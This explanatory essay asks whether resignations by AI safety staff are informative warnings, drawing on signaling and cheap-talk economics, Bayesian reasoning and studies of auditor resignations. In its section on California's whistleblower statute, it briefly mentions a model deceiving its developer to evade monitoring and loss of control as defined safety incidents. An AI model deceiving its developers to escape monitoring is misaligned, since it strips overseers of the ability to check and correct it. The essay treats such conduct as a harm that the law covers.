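# Do safety resignations work as credible warnings about AI developers?

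## What a safety resignation is and why outsiders look to it for information

A safety resignation is a voluntary departure from an AI developer that the person leaving attributes at least partly to concern about safety. AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train large AI models. People who resign over safety often explain why publicly, in a newspaper essay or a long social media post, and journalists, legislators and investors then have to decide how seriously to take the explanation.

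Outsiders have some reason to pay attention to safety resignations, because much of the evidence about how dangerous a model is stays inside the company that built it. This evidence includes unreleased models, safety test results and arguments over whether to launch. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that in August 2026 Anthropic's staff were heavily using an internal model that seemed stronger than Mythos, its top model at the time, and that the company had no plans to release it. Outsiders knew about the model because Anthropic described it in a risk report, but they could not test it. Anthropic also wrote in the report that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Without tests that can detect such gains, assessments presumably depend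 more on the judgement of the people who work with the model, which outsiders cannot inspect either.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that the companies knew a good deal that the public did not about what their systems could do and how well the safeguards worked. They wrote that the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else, while confidentiality agreements kept staff quiet. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it protects people who report illegal acts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) pointed out that a company may break no law when it releases a model in breach of its own safety policy.

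California has since closed part of the gap with SB 53, a 2025 law that binds the largest developers to the safety frameworks they publish and requires them to report serious incidents to the state. But the public may never see those reports, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, and the law protects staff who raise concerns with the authorities or with certain people inside the company. A senior employee's departure is more visible, because a company can restrict what they say but can hardly hide that they have left.

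### Safety-critical staff

Some people who leave an AI developer are better placed than others to know about the dangers of its models. Safety-critical staff are those whose job is to find, measure or reduce these dangers, or to approve a model's release. They include researchers who test whether a new model can be coaxed into helping with a biological weapon, and managers who sign off on its launch.

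California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a closely related category, the "covered employee", as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes injury or loss, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts if this happens outside a test and materially increases the catastrophic risk.

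It is unclear which employees the statute covers. The Institute for Law & AI says the definition could be read broadly to include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because stolen weights are on the statute's list, or narrowly to include only the safety team, or even only those members who deal with catastrophic risks. The institute thinks most people whose work touches AI safety are probably covered, but *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*, published in Tech Policy Press, calls the definition quite narrow. Courts may have to settle the question. The statute also excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. That exclusion makes little sense as a guide to who has inside information, because contractors see the results of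 the tests they run.

A safety resignation can come from someone whose job isn't safety. David Robinson, whose resignation from OpenAI became public on 3 October 2026, had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, described his work as research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, in a resignation post quoted in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026). Robinson could see directly how carefully OpenAI checked its models, while Coxon would have known more about how capable Anthropic's next models were likely to be.

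### Dismissals, moves to rivals and ordinary exits

The word "voluntary" in the definition excludes dismissals. A dismissal is the company's choice, and outsiders first learn from it the company's opinion of the employee. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They worked on safety and had allegedly shared the material with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). Outsiders might well want to know more about that case, but it doesn't meet the definition of a safety resignation.

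The person leaving and the company sometimes disagree about whether the departure was voluntary. When two co-founders left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026, they posted friendly farewells, but Musk made it sound as though he had pushed them out, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

Someone who leaves for a competitor may be both protesting and taking a better job. The people who founded Anthropic left OpenAI together because they disagreed with its approach to safety, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), and their new company then added to the competitive pressure in the industry. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* mentions two safety leaders who later left OpenAI and joined other AI companies. A co-founder in charge of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) went to Anthropic in August 2024, and a safety lead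 left that November and later joined a start-up, Thinking Machines. A move like this is a safety resignation if the person gives safety as a reason, but outsiders still have to allow for whatever the new employer offered.

People also leave safety jobs because they tire of the work, fall ill, or lose out in a reorganisation. OpenAI's head of safety, head of ethics and chief futurist announced their exits in the same week of August 2026 as its former chief operating officer. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) attributed the company's recent changes mainly to strategy before a stock-market listing. The Next Web, covering the exit of a safety head at OpenAI that year, instead described it as part of a two-year run of departures and disbanded safety teams. Such an exit could reflect routine reorganisation or neglect of safety, and the departure alone does not show which.

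All this sorting relies on the reason that the leaver or the company gives, which may not be the real one. The definition therefore misses people who leave because they are alarmed about safety but don't say so. One person in *OpenAI exodus*, a survey of that company's departures in 2024, answered "no comment" when asked why he had quit. The definition also includes people who would have left anyway and cited safety because it sounded dignified. Changing the definition wouldn't fix either problem, because outsiders can't observe motives.

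### Informative and influential

A safety resignation can "work" as a warning in two senses. It is informative if a careful observer who hears of it should change their estimate of the danger. It is influential if people believe the warning and act on it, as when a legislator drafts a bill or the company postpones a launch. A resignation can be informative without being influential, or the reverse.

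Public reaction to warnings from AI insiders has varied. In February 2026, after a cluster of exits and warnings, Axios wrote in *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) that the subject hardly registered in the White House and Congress. Seven months later, Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and US senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. It is hard to tell how much of the reaction was due to the posts. In *AISN #81*, a newsletter of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public attention after the posts, but say that the heads of the AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown themselves. The size of the audience is also evidence of the posts' influence, but doesn't show whether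 a careful reader learned anything about the danger.

People tend to treat a resignation's being informative and its being influential as the same thing. On the day Robinson's essay appeared, Matias (2026), an acquaintance who thought him principled and pragmatic, wrote that when such a man decides a problem is too ingrained to fix from the inside, others need to notice and take action. Noticing relates to whether the resignation is informative, and taking action to whether it is influential. The inference also depends on knowing Robinson. Matias had grounds to believe that he would not quit over something small, but most people who read the news had no such basis for judging.

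### What the leaver is warning about

Observers who want to revise their estimate of danger after a resignation need to know which danger it concerns. A person who resigns may be objecting to a specific act by one company, to a company's general conduct, or to the technology itself, whoever builds it. Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI on 7 March 2026 over a specific act, an agreement with the Pentagon. Robinson objected to OpenAI's general conduct, but extended some of his criticism to the rest of the industry. Coxon came closest to warning about the technology, though he also faulted both of the companies he had worked for. People who resign rarely object to only one of these things, so a reader has to separate the objections within each warning.

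The three differ in how far anyone can check them. When a warning is about a specific act, outsiders can ask whether the contract exists and what is in it, though they learn little about other companies from it. A complaint about general conduct is harder to check because it sums up many small decisions that the leaver saw and the reader did not. OpenAI answered Robinson by saying that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, Reuters reported. A reader with only the essay and the reply has no direct way to tell which is accurate.

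A warning about the technology, if it is right, raises the estimate of danger for every developer and gives no reason to trust one over another. It is also the kind of warning easiest to get from people who have not resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. She also reports that two team leaders at Anthropic publicly backed parts of Coxon's warning while keeping their jobs. Someone who resigns might add to these opinions by describing what they saw in models that nobody outside the company has used.

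### Auditors and independent directors

There are few AI companies, and safety resignations from them are recent, so these cases alone can hardly show how often such warnings prove right. Corporate finance has a far longer record of insiders who monitor a company and sometimes resign.

An auditor is an outside accounting firm that a company pays to examine its financial statements and give an opinion on whether they present a fair picture. The auditor checks the evidence behind the published accounts, which shareholders don't see. It reads contracts, asks banks to confirm balances, tests the controls meant to prevent fraud, and questions managers about estimates, such as how many customers will never pay their bills. If the managers refuse to correct a figure or withhold documents, the auditor is often the first outsider to find out.

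An auditor's opinion is valuable only while investors trust the firm that signs it. A large audit firm has many clients, so one exposed failure can cost it much more than any single client pays. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after it emerged that the energy company Enron, whose accounts it had approved, had hidden much of its debt. An auditor that begins to distrust a client therefore has a reason to give up the fee and resign. But auditors may also resign because the fee is too low or the client has outgrown them, and clients sometimes dismiss their auditors. Outsiders therefore have to work out which departures signal a problem, as they do when people leave AI developers.

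An independent director is a board member who does not work for the company's management and has no significant business tie to the company. The board hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, and its independent members are there to watch the managers on the shareholders' behalf. They read budgets, forecasts and the findings of internal investigations, and those on the audit committee hear from the auditor in private. They see a wider range of the company's affairs than an auditor does, but in less depth, because they meet only periodically and depend heavily on what the managers choose to show them.

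Directors also have reputations to protect. Many sit on several boards or hope to, and if they are present during a scandal, other companies may stop offering them seats and shareholders may sue. Leaving early can limit the damage, so a director who sees trouble coming has a reason to resign, and an equal reason to do it quietly, with a polite letter about other commitments.

Researchers have studied both groups for decades, largely because there is so much data. Listed companies need auditors and boards, so there have been thousands of departures, and corrected accounts, lawsuits and bankruptcies show what happened to the companies afterwards. Researchers can find the date of many of these departures, and sometimes a reason, in Form 8-K, which US listed companies must file within days of certain events. They can also use the share price to measure how far investors, with their own money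 at stake, changed their view of the company when the news came out.

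## Theory: when quitting tells others something

A safety resignation is informative only if people who have seen something alarming resign more often than people who have not. Whether they do depends largely on what each group would lose by quitting. Economists have modeled this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants and salesmen, and their models fit safety researchers with some changes.

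### Costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be and sees only characteristics such as age and education. Spence called these characteristics "signals" if applicants can change them, usually by giving something up.

In his main example, weaker applicants are worth 1 to the employer and stronger applicants are worth 2. Each unit of education costs a weaker applicant 1 and a stronger applicant 1/2, counting both money and effort. The employer believes that anyone with at least y* units belongs to the stronger group, so it pays them 2 and everyone else 1. A weaker applicant who gets y* units ends up with 2 − y*, and does better with no education if y* is more than 1. A stronger applicant who gets y* units ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 as long as y* is less than 2. Any threshold between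 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and the employer's belief proves correct even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

Education works as a signal here because it is less of a burden for people who have the trait the employer wants. If it were equally burdensome for everyone, however heavy the burden, people with and without the trait would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it. A costly signal, then, is an act that persuades because someone who lacked the belief or quality it conveys would not find it worth doing.

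Resigning can meet this condition. Two researchers with the same pay give up the same money when they quit, but the one who thinks the company is building something dangerous also escapes a job that has become hard to bear. Spence counted psychological burdens along with money, so the worried researcher gives up less overall by quitting.

Resignations differ from hiring, though, because people who read resignation letters seldom find out who was right. Spence's employer hires repeatedly, so it learns how productive people are and corrects any mistaken belief. Resignation is also all or nothing, while applicants can get a little more or less education. Spence showed why that matters with an example in which education comes only in lots of one or three units. One unit doesn't set the stronger applicants apart because weaker applicants would find it worth getting too, and the higher wage isn't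 enough to make three units worthwhile even for the stronger ones, so nobody signals.

### Two researchers with shares and a job offer

In a hypothetical example, two safety researchers at an AI developer each hold $1.5 million in unvested shares, which they receive only if they stay until a set date. Each also has an offer from another employer worth $0.4 million more than their present salary. One is worried about the company's models and would pay $1.6 million to stop contributing to them, while the other is not worried and would pay nothing.

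The worried researcher would gain $0.5 million by quitting (0.4 + 1.6 − 1.5), while the unworried one would lose $1.1 million (0.4 − 1.5). Only the worried researcher resigns, so an outsider who knows these figures can infer from a resignation that the researcher was worried.

| Case (millions of dollars) | Shares lost | Outside rewards | Worried researcher's gain from quitting | Unworried researcher's gain from quitting | Who quits |
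|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.5 | 0.4 | +0.5 | −1.1 | Only the worried |
| Generous job offer | 1.5 | 1.9 | +2.0 | +0.4 | Both |
| Ordinary offer plus fame | 1.5 | 1.7 | +1.8 | +0.2 | Both |
| Larger shareholding | 3.0 | 0.4 | −1.0 | −2.6 | Neither |

In general, only worried researchers quit when the shares they would lose are worth more than the outside rewards, and the difference is less than what getting out is worth to them. A rival's offer of $1.9 million breaks this condition because it is worth more than the shares, so the unworried researcher accepts it too. Spence noticed the same problem with education, which may stop working as a signal if it pays so well relative to its cost that everyone invests in it.

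Fame has the same effect in the table, if speaking fees, a book contract and public standing are together worth $1.3 million. Outsiders may find it harder to allow for fame than for a job offer, since a move to a rival is usually visible. Fame goes only to people who say they are alarmed, so it gives an unworried researcher a reason to leave and to lie about why. This incentive is somewhat limited because a leaver whom nobody believes will not be famous for long, but audiences would have to catch a fair number of pretenders before they became more careful.

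The last row shows the opposite problem. When the shares are worth $3 million, even the worried researcher stays, so outsiders can't tell from the lack of resignations whether anyone is worried. A rising share price can therefore stop worried researchers from quitting even when they think the work is as dangerous as before.

The sum someone forfeits is also an unreliable measure of how strongly they hold their belief, because the same loss hurts some people more than others. A researcher who has already made $50 million will miss $1.5 million less than a colleague with a mortgage will. Outsiders can only guess how much the loss hurts a particular person.

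A formal model of American courts supports the idea that warnings are more informative when people must give something up to make them. In *Whistleblowing and compliance in the judicial hierarchy*, a potential whistleblower can, at some personal loss, alert a higher court that a lower court is not complying with it, and these alerts are most informative when they are rare. If safety staff lost nothing by resigning, they might do so over small disagreements as well as large ones, and outsiders would learn less from each resignation.

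### What the leaver's words add

People who resign over safety usually say why. Most of the explanation is cheap talk, meaning a statement that carries no direct penalty for the speaker, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still inform people, but only roughly. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose action then affects them both. It shows that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

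The width of the ranges depends on how far the two sides' interests differ. *Cheap Talk with an Exit Option* (Shimizu, 2016) sets out a simple version in which the truth, t, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an action equal to t, and the sender wants t + b, where b is the sender's bias. The sender can use N ranges only if b is less than 1/(2N(N − 1)), so two ranges require a bias below 1/4 and three require a bias below 1/12.

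Suppose a model's danger is measured from 0 to 1, and a researcher wants rules that are 0.1 stricter than a legislator would choose on the same facts. The researcher can then convey at most two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". A legislator who hears "above 0.3" will act as if the danger were 0.65, the middle of that range, even if the researcher has seen evidence that it is 0.95. Stronger words would not help, because a researcher who had seen evidence of 0.6 would also want to use them. This is one reason to look at what people give up as well as what they say.

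Some statements in a resignation letter are more credible than cheap talk because others can check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into those about cheap talk and those in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, because the information is verifiable. A letter will often contain both kinds of statement, since claims about specific acts are easier to check than complaints about a company's general conduct.

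Whistleblowers can sometimes hand over evidence, whereas a researcher who resigns without releasing documents mainly reveals a belief. A model by the political scientist Michael Ting assumes that an employee who goes over a manager's head reveals a project's quality to a politician. The politician can then override the manager's decision without having to guess at the employee's motives.

### Sincere leavers can be wrong

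Even when only worried employees quit, the cost of quitting is evidence that they are sincere, but not that they are right. An employee who is completely convinced of a mistaken view will give up $1.5 million as readily as one whose view is correct.

Spence also noted in a footnote that a characteristic can be a signal for one type of job and not for another, because how hard it is to acquire may depend on one ability but not the other. Resigning is easier for people who are more worried. It would also be easier for people whose warnings are accurate if those who turned out to be wrong suffered for it later, for instance by losing their professional reputation. That could happen to someone who predicts that a named product will fail within months, but it is much less likely to happen to someone who warns of a catastrophe at an unspecified date, since critics may never be able to show that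 the warning was mistaken.

Accuracy depends on what the leaver could see and how well they judged it. The effect of both can be put into numbers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, uses it in a form that compares two possibilities, which amounts to this:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

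The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a company is hiding a serious safety problem. A researcher on the testing team has an 80 percent chance of becoming worried if the problem exists and a 10 percent chance if it does not. If the researcher quits when worried and stays otherwise, a resignation is 8 times as likely when the problem exists as when it does not (a likelihood ratio of 8). A resignation should therefore raise the outsider's odds to 8 to 9, or a probability of about 47 percent.

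A second researcher works far from the tests and is anxious by temperament. This person has a 40 percent chance of becoming worried if the problem exists and a 30 percent chance if it does not. The likelihood ratio is only 1.33, so the outsider's estimate rises from 10 percent to about 13 percent. Both researchers are equally sincere. Requiring a greater sacrifice to quit would not make the second resignation more informative, because quitting can at most reveal the researcher's worry, which is weak evidence of a problem.

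The ratio also depends on what the evidence is. For example, a safety team might have 100 members, each with a 2 percent chance of resigning over safety in a given year if the company is careful and a 6 percent chance if it is careless. If one particular member, chosen beforehand, resigns, the likelihood ratio for carelessness is 3. News that somebody on the team has resigned is much weaker evidence. If the members decide independently, the chance of at least one resignation is 87 percent at the careful company and 99.8 percent at the careless one, a ratio of only 1.15. Learning that there was exactly one resignation all year should reassure the outsider, since about six would be expected at a careless company. Headlines about a single departure rarely include the size of the team or the total number of resignations, and readers need both. They also need realistic values for the ratio, which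 researchers can estimate only where they have many departures and know what happened afterwards.

### Five leavers with the same source of alarm

Several resignations can be stronger evidence than one. If five people resign, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and their decisions are independent, an outsider can multiply the ratios to get 243. An outsider who starts at odds of 1 to 9 then ends at 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 percent.

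The multiplication assumes that resignations are independent in the sense that, given whether the company is dangerous, one person's resignation does not make another's more likely. Five researchers at a dangerous company may still all resign because it is dangerous. Milgrom makes the same assumption about a seller's separate pieces of data in part of his analysis.

Now suppose that all five read the same internal memo. The chance that someone writes such a memo is 60 percent if the problem is real and 20 percent if it isn't. Each person who reads it has a 50 percent chance of resigning, whether or not the memo is correct, and nobody resigns without it. One resignation still has a likelihood ratio of 3, because it shows that the memo exists. The outsider learns nothing more from the other four, so the probability of a hidden problem stays at 25 percent after all five resign.

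Most real cases probably fall between these two. The five readers are experts, and may be better than chance at spotting a bad memo. If each resigns with a probability of 50 percent when the memo is correct and 40 percent when it is wrong, each resignation multiplies the combined ratio by 1.25. This brings the ratio to about 9 and the outsider's estimate to about 50 percent. Five departures are then stronger evidence than one, but much weaker evidence than five separate discoveries.

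One resignation can also lead to others. Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026), an economics blog post about American officials quitting in protest, points out that a resignation can create common knowledge, so that everyone knows that everyone else knows. Its standard example is Elliot Richardson, the US attorney general who resigned in 1973 when President Nixon ordered him to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. Colleagues who had kept their doubts private may feel able to leave once someone senior has left. That makes the first resignation more influential, but the departures that follow are not fully independent evidence.

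### Leaving or staying to argue

An employee who is unhappy with an organisation can leave, or stay and complain. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* calls these "exit" and "voice". He assumed that exit generally requires no sacrifice, except from people who feel loyal, while voice takes time and effort. He later wrote that this reasoning suited normal times, and that the American protests of 1970 had reminded him of exceptions. A researcher with unvested shares is another exception, because leaving is expensive. Quitting would be a weak signal if it required no sacrifice, as in Hirschman's usual case.

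A researcher who resigns also loses influence. They can no longer object at launch meetings or see new test results, and their knowledge of the company's models soon goes out of date.

The threat to leave can make an employee's complaints more believable. In Shimizu's model, an employee speaks, the employer acts, and the employee then decides whether to leave. If the employer badly wants to keep the employee, and the employee would be almost as well off elsewhere, the employer has to do nearly what the employee wants. The employee then has little reason to exaggerate, so complaints can be informative even when the two sides' interests are so far apart that words alone would convey nothing. Large unvested shareholdings make the threat less believable to the employer, although they make an actual resignation more convincing to the public.

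Hirschman also argued that the people who care most about quality may be the first to leave, depriving the organisation of its best critics. Marginal Revolution describes principled resignations as a form of adverse selection, in which the good leave, the bad stay and the institution deteriorates. A quiet year after a run of resignations is therefore weak evidence to outsiders that the company has improved. If only four people on a team of ten would object to a risky launch, and all four resign in the spring, nobody will object to a launch in the autumn, however risky it is.

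The people who are most concerned may not be the first to leave. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) presents a formal model of civil servants under a president who imposes policies on their agency. Some of the civil servants care about policy and others only about their wages. In the model, quitting does not change the policy, but it gives people who dislike the policy "clean hands" because they no longer have to carry it out. Moderates are the most likely to quit. Opponents of the president with more extreme views often stay because they hope to shape policy under a friendlier successor. Some very moderate officials also stay under a president of their own side because they expect to soften later policies.

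The result depends partly on elections. A safety researcher who disagrees strongly with a company's founders has less reason to wait for new leadership if the founders are likely to stay in charge for decades, so Hirschman's pattern may be more common at AI developers. But the model is still a good reason not to assume that those who remain are content. They may not care, may be waiting for new leadership, or may think they can do more good inside.

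### What silence means

Many people leave an AI developer without giving a reason. According to a well-known argument, observers should read this silence as bad news. Milgrom illustrates the argument with a salesman who knows a product's quality and can prove it. The salesman may withhold facts but cannot lie about them.

If quality runs from 1 to 10, a salesman whose product rates 10 will prove it, since that brings the best price. Buyers then know that any product without proof rates 9 at most, so a salesman with a 9 will want to prove that too. The same reasoning applies to each lower rating, until only the worst product is left without proof. Buyers assume the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so his best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had earlier given essentially the same argument.

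Applied to departures, the argument is that people who leave on good terms would say they have no safety concerns, so those who say nothing probably have some. The argument fits a company's silence somewhat better. If every developer runs the same safety test and one does not publish its score, readers have good reason to be suspicious, because they know the score exists and the company could release it.

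An observer usually doesn't know whether a silent leaver has anything to report or is free to report it. Milgrom said that his result requires buyers to be able to verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". If they can't tell how much a salesman knows, a salesman with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news. A leaver may likewise have nothing to report, because they worked on something unrelated to the danger or left to look after a parent. Or they may have a great deal to report but not be free to do so, for example because of a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise a former employer.

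Suppose that 100 people leave a company and 10 of them are seriously worried about safety. If the other 90 all publish a note saying that they have no concerns, an observer can infer that anyone who stays silent is worried, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies. But if only half of the 90 write a note and half of the worried speak out, 50 people stay silent, of whom 5 are worried. That is 10 percent, the same proportion as among all the leavers, so an observer can't use a person's silence to judge whether they are worried.

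If non-disparagement agreements then keep 9 of the 10 worried people quiet, 54 people leave silently, and 9 of them, or about 17 percent, are worried. Observers should be slightly more suspicious of all 54 departures, but they can't tell which 9 people were worried.

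## Auditor resignations: share prices, loan decisions and later trouble

Most research on how outsiders respond to an auditor's resignation uses share prices. Investors have money at stake, so prices are probably a better guide to their beliefs than survey answers would be.

### How an event study works

An event study measures how a share price moved around an announcement, after removing the movement of the market. If a share falls 2 percent on a day when the whole market falls 2 percent, the announcement probably had little to do with it. Researchers therefore calculate an abnormal return, the part of the share's return that the movement of the market does not explain:

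abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

In *Modeling Market Reactions to Auditor Changes Using Variable Selection Algorithms*, Holowczak, Louton and colleagues (2019) predicted each share's returns from how it usually moved with the market, based on 180 days of its earlier returns. They left a gap of 16 days before the period they were studying, which helps keep early rumours out of the estimate.

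Suppose a share usually moves 1.2 percent when the market moves 1 percent. On the day the company announces that its auditor has resigned, the market rises 1 percent and the share falls 2 percent. The predicted return was +1.2 percent, so the abnormal return is −2 − 1.2 = −3.2 percent. If the next day's abnormal return is −0.8 percent, the cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −4 percent. Researchers average these figures over many companies, because any one company may have released other news at the same time.

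*Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) explains that the method relies on investors being rational, so that prices reflect news immediately. Even then, an abnormal return only shows what investors infer from the news. The price would fall by the same 3.2 percent whether the company later collapsed or its accounts turned out to be perfect. A fall is therefore evidence that a resignation influenced investors, but researchers have to look at later events to learn whether the resignation was informative.

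A small fall in the share price is hard to interpret, because investors may have expected the resignation. Suppose a company is worth $100 million if its auditor stays and $95 million if the auditor resigns. If investors already think a resignation is 60 percent likely, they will value the company at about $97 million. The resignation then lowers the price by only about 2 percent, even though the company is worth 5 percent less than if the auditor had stayed.

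### Falls in price, with and without a stated reason

Donald Wells and Martha Loudder found that share prices fell when companies released the Form 8-K reporting their auditor's resignation. Most companies did not disclose why the auditor resigned. In their summary in the American Accounting Association's *Contents of Auditing* (1997), Wells and Loudder suggest investors may have taken the resignation as a sign that the auditor knew something bad about the company or its managers. The sample was small, at 86 cases from 1988 to 1991, according to Holowczak and colleagues.

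British investors reacted similarly. Dunn, Hillier and Marshall (1999), in *The market reaction to auditor resignations*, found that share prices fell on the date of the resignation letter, even though very few letters reported a problem, which UK law requires them to do if there is one. The size of the fall was related to the audit firm's size. Dunn and colleagues describe resignation as a costly signal, especially when the client is a listed company.

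Auditors who resign seem to give up higher fees than usual. Griffin and Lont (2011), in *Audit fees around dismissals and resignations*, found that auditors charged unusually high fees before they resigned and unusually low fees before clients dismissed them. But Griffin and Lont take the high fees as a sign that these clients needed unusual amounts of work, so the auditors may have given up much less in profit than in fees.

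After an auditor resigns, the share price falls further at some companies than at others. Shu (2000), in *Auditor resignations*, found that auditors were more likely to resign when a client had become a greater legal risk or when auditor and client were no longer a good match. The mismatches seemed to come mainly from changes in the audit firms, which suggests that some resignations had little to do with the client's honesty. Share prices fell on average, by an amount that varied with the risk of a lawsuit. According to *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018), Griffin and Lont (2010) reported especially large falls at companies with a higher risk of bankruptcy or a history of lawsuits by investors.

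Bayes' rule offers one explanation for why investors reacted most strongly at companies they already had reason to distrust. Suppose an auditor is eight times as likely to resign from a company with serious accounting trouble as from one without it. If investors put the chance of trouble at 1 percent, a resignation raises it to about 7 percent. If they put it at 20 percent, the same resignation raises it to 67 percent, a much larger change.

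A later American study cast doubt on whether resignations move share prices by themselves. Beneish, Hopkins and colleagues (2005), in *Do auditor resignations reduce uncertainty about the quality of firms’ financial reporting?*, examined 109 resignations from 1994 to 1998. Prices fell in the roughly one quarter of cases where the announcement came with news of a disagreement over accounting or over the company's internal controls against errors and fraud. The researchers found no effect on the price in the remaining cases, which had no such explanation, and concluded that a resignation is not informative by itself.

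Beneish and colleagues also found that when the media reported an unexplained resignation, share prices rose at struggling companies that the auditor had kept as clients in the same industry. The researchers think that auditors review their riskiest clients from time to time, so a company that keeps its auditor while a similar one loses it has passed the review. This is hard to reconcile with their view that the resignation reveals nothing about the client that lost its auditor, unless investors already expected that client to fail the review.

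Other evidence suggests that investors respond to the problems disclosed when an auditor leaves. When a US company changes auditors, it must disclose certain "reportable events", such as a warning from the auditor about weak internal controls or unreliable statements by managers. *Market reactions to disclosure of reportable events* (Whisenant, Sankaraguruswamy and Raghunandan, 2003) covers 1,264 auditor changes from 1993 to 1996, 118 of which involved a reportable event. The average abnormal return around those 118 disclosures was −2.75 percent over three days and −5.53 percent over seven. An effect remained after allowing for whether the auditor had resigned. Doubts about reliability affected prices more than weak controls did.

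The doubts also seem to last. *Market Response to Earnings Surprises Conditional on Reasons for an Auditor Change* covers 802 auditor changes from late 1991 to late 1997. After a company changed auditors over a disagreement or fees, its share price responded less to unexpected profits or losses, presumably because investors trusted the figures less.

### Why studies of a few days disagree

Holowczak and colleagues reviewed this research and reran several earlier models on 1,133 auditor changes from 2001 to 2018, measuring returns from three days before each filing to three days after. In the two models that included resignations, returns were 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points higher after resignations than after other auditor changes. Returns were roughly 1.5 to 2.6 points lower when a disagreement was stated. None of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the best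 model explained only 5 percent of the variation in returns.

This sample is larger and more recent than most, so the result counts against any claim that share prices reliably fall when an auditor resigns. But the study had complete data for fewer than a fifth of the 6,942 auditor changes it started with. If small, troubled companies were more likely to have missing data, the study may have left out many of the resignations that would have alarmed investors. The models also control for some of the problems that companies disclose, which may remove part of the bad news that a resignation brings.

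The results may also conflict because investors react outside the few days that most studies examine. Choi, Mande and Son (2019), in *How do investors react to auditor resignations?*, found that prices began to fall 60 days before the announcement and kept falling for at least 30 days after it. News of the resignation may have leaked early, or investors may have already noticed the same poor results that worried the auditor. In the second case, investors learned less from the resignation than the total fall suggests. Event studies assume that prices adjust at once. The fall after the announcement casts doubt on that assumption, although further bad news in those weeks could also explain it.

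A longer period captures slower reactions but makes small ones harder to detect, because share prices move for many reasons. Suppose that the daily abnormal return of a typical small company has a standard deviation (its usual variation) of 4 percentage points. With 100 such companies, the average three-day abnormal return has a standard error (margin of error) of about 0.7 points, so a true fall of 2 percent will usually stand out. Over the 91 days from 60 before the announcement to 30 after, the standard error grows to about 3.8 points, and a fall of 2 percent can't be distinguished from chance.

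Studies also cover different mixes of resignations. If prices fall only when a company discloses a problem, the average price change depends on how many companies in the sample disclosed one. Choi and colleagues found that investors reacted negatively to reportable events in the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that tightened the rules on company accounts. They think investors had stopped treating every resignation as bad news and had begun to look at the reasons for each one.

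### Resignations that look like dismissals

Investors usually regard an auditor's resignation as worse news than a dismissal. A company may dismiss its auditor to get a lower fee, better service or a firm that knows its industry, and some companies change auditors every few years by policy. A resignation is more likely to follow a disagreement with management.

However, the company reports whether its auditor resigned or was dismissed, and the label can mislead. A company that expects its auditor to resign can dismiss the firm first. An auditor that has decided to leave can also give the client enough notice to find a replacement and make an orderly change. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* points out that the dismissal in the first case may be much worse news than the resignation in the second. In *Auditor Resignations, Litigation Risk and Litigation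 Experience*, Scholz (2003) compared resignations and dismissals in the computer industry from 1988 to 1995 and found them similar, which suggested to her that some dismissals were really resignations.

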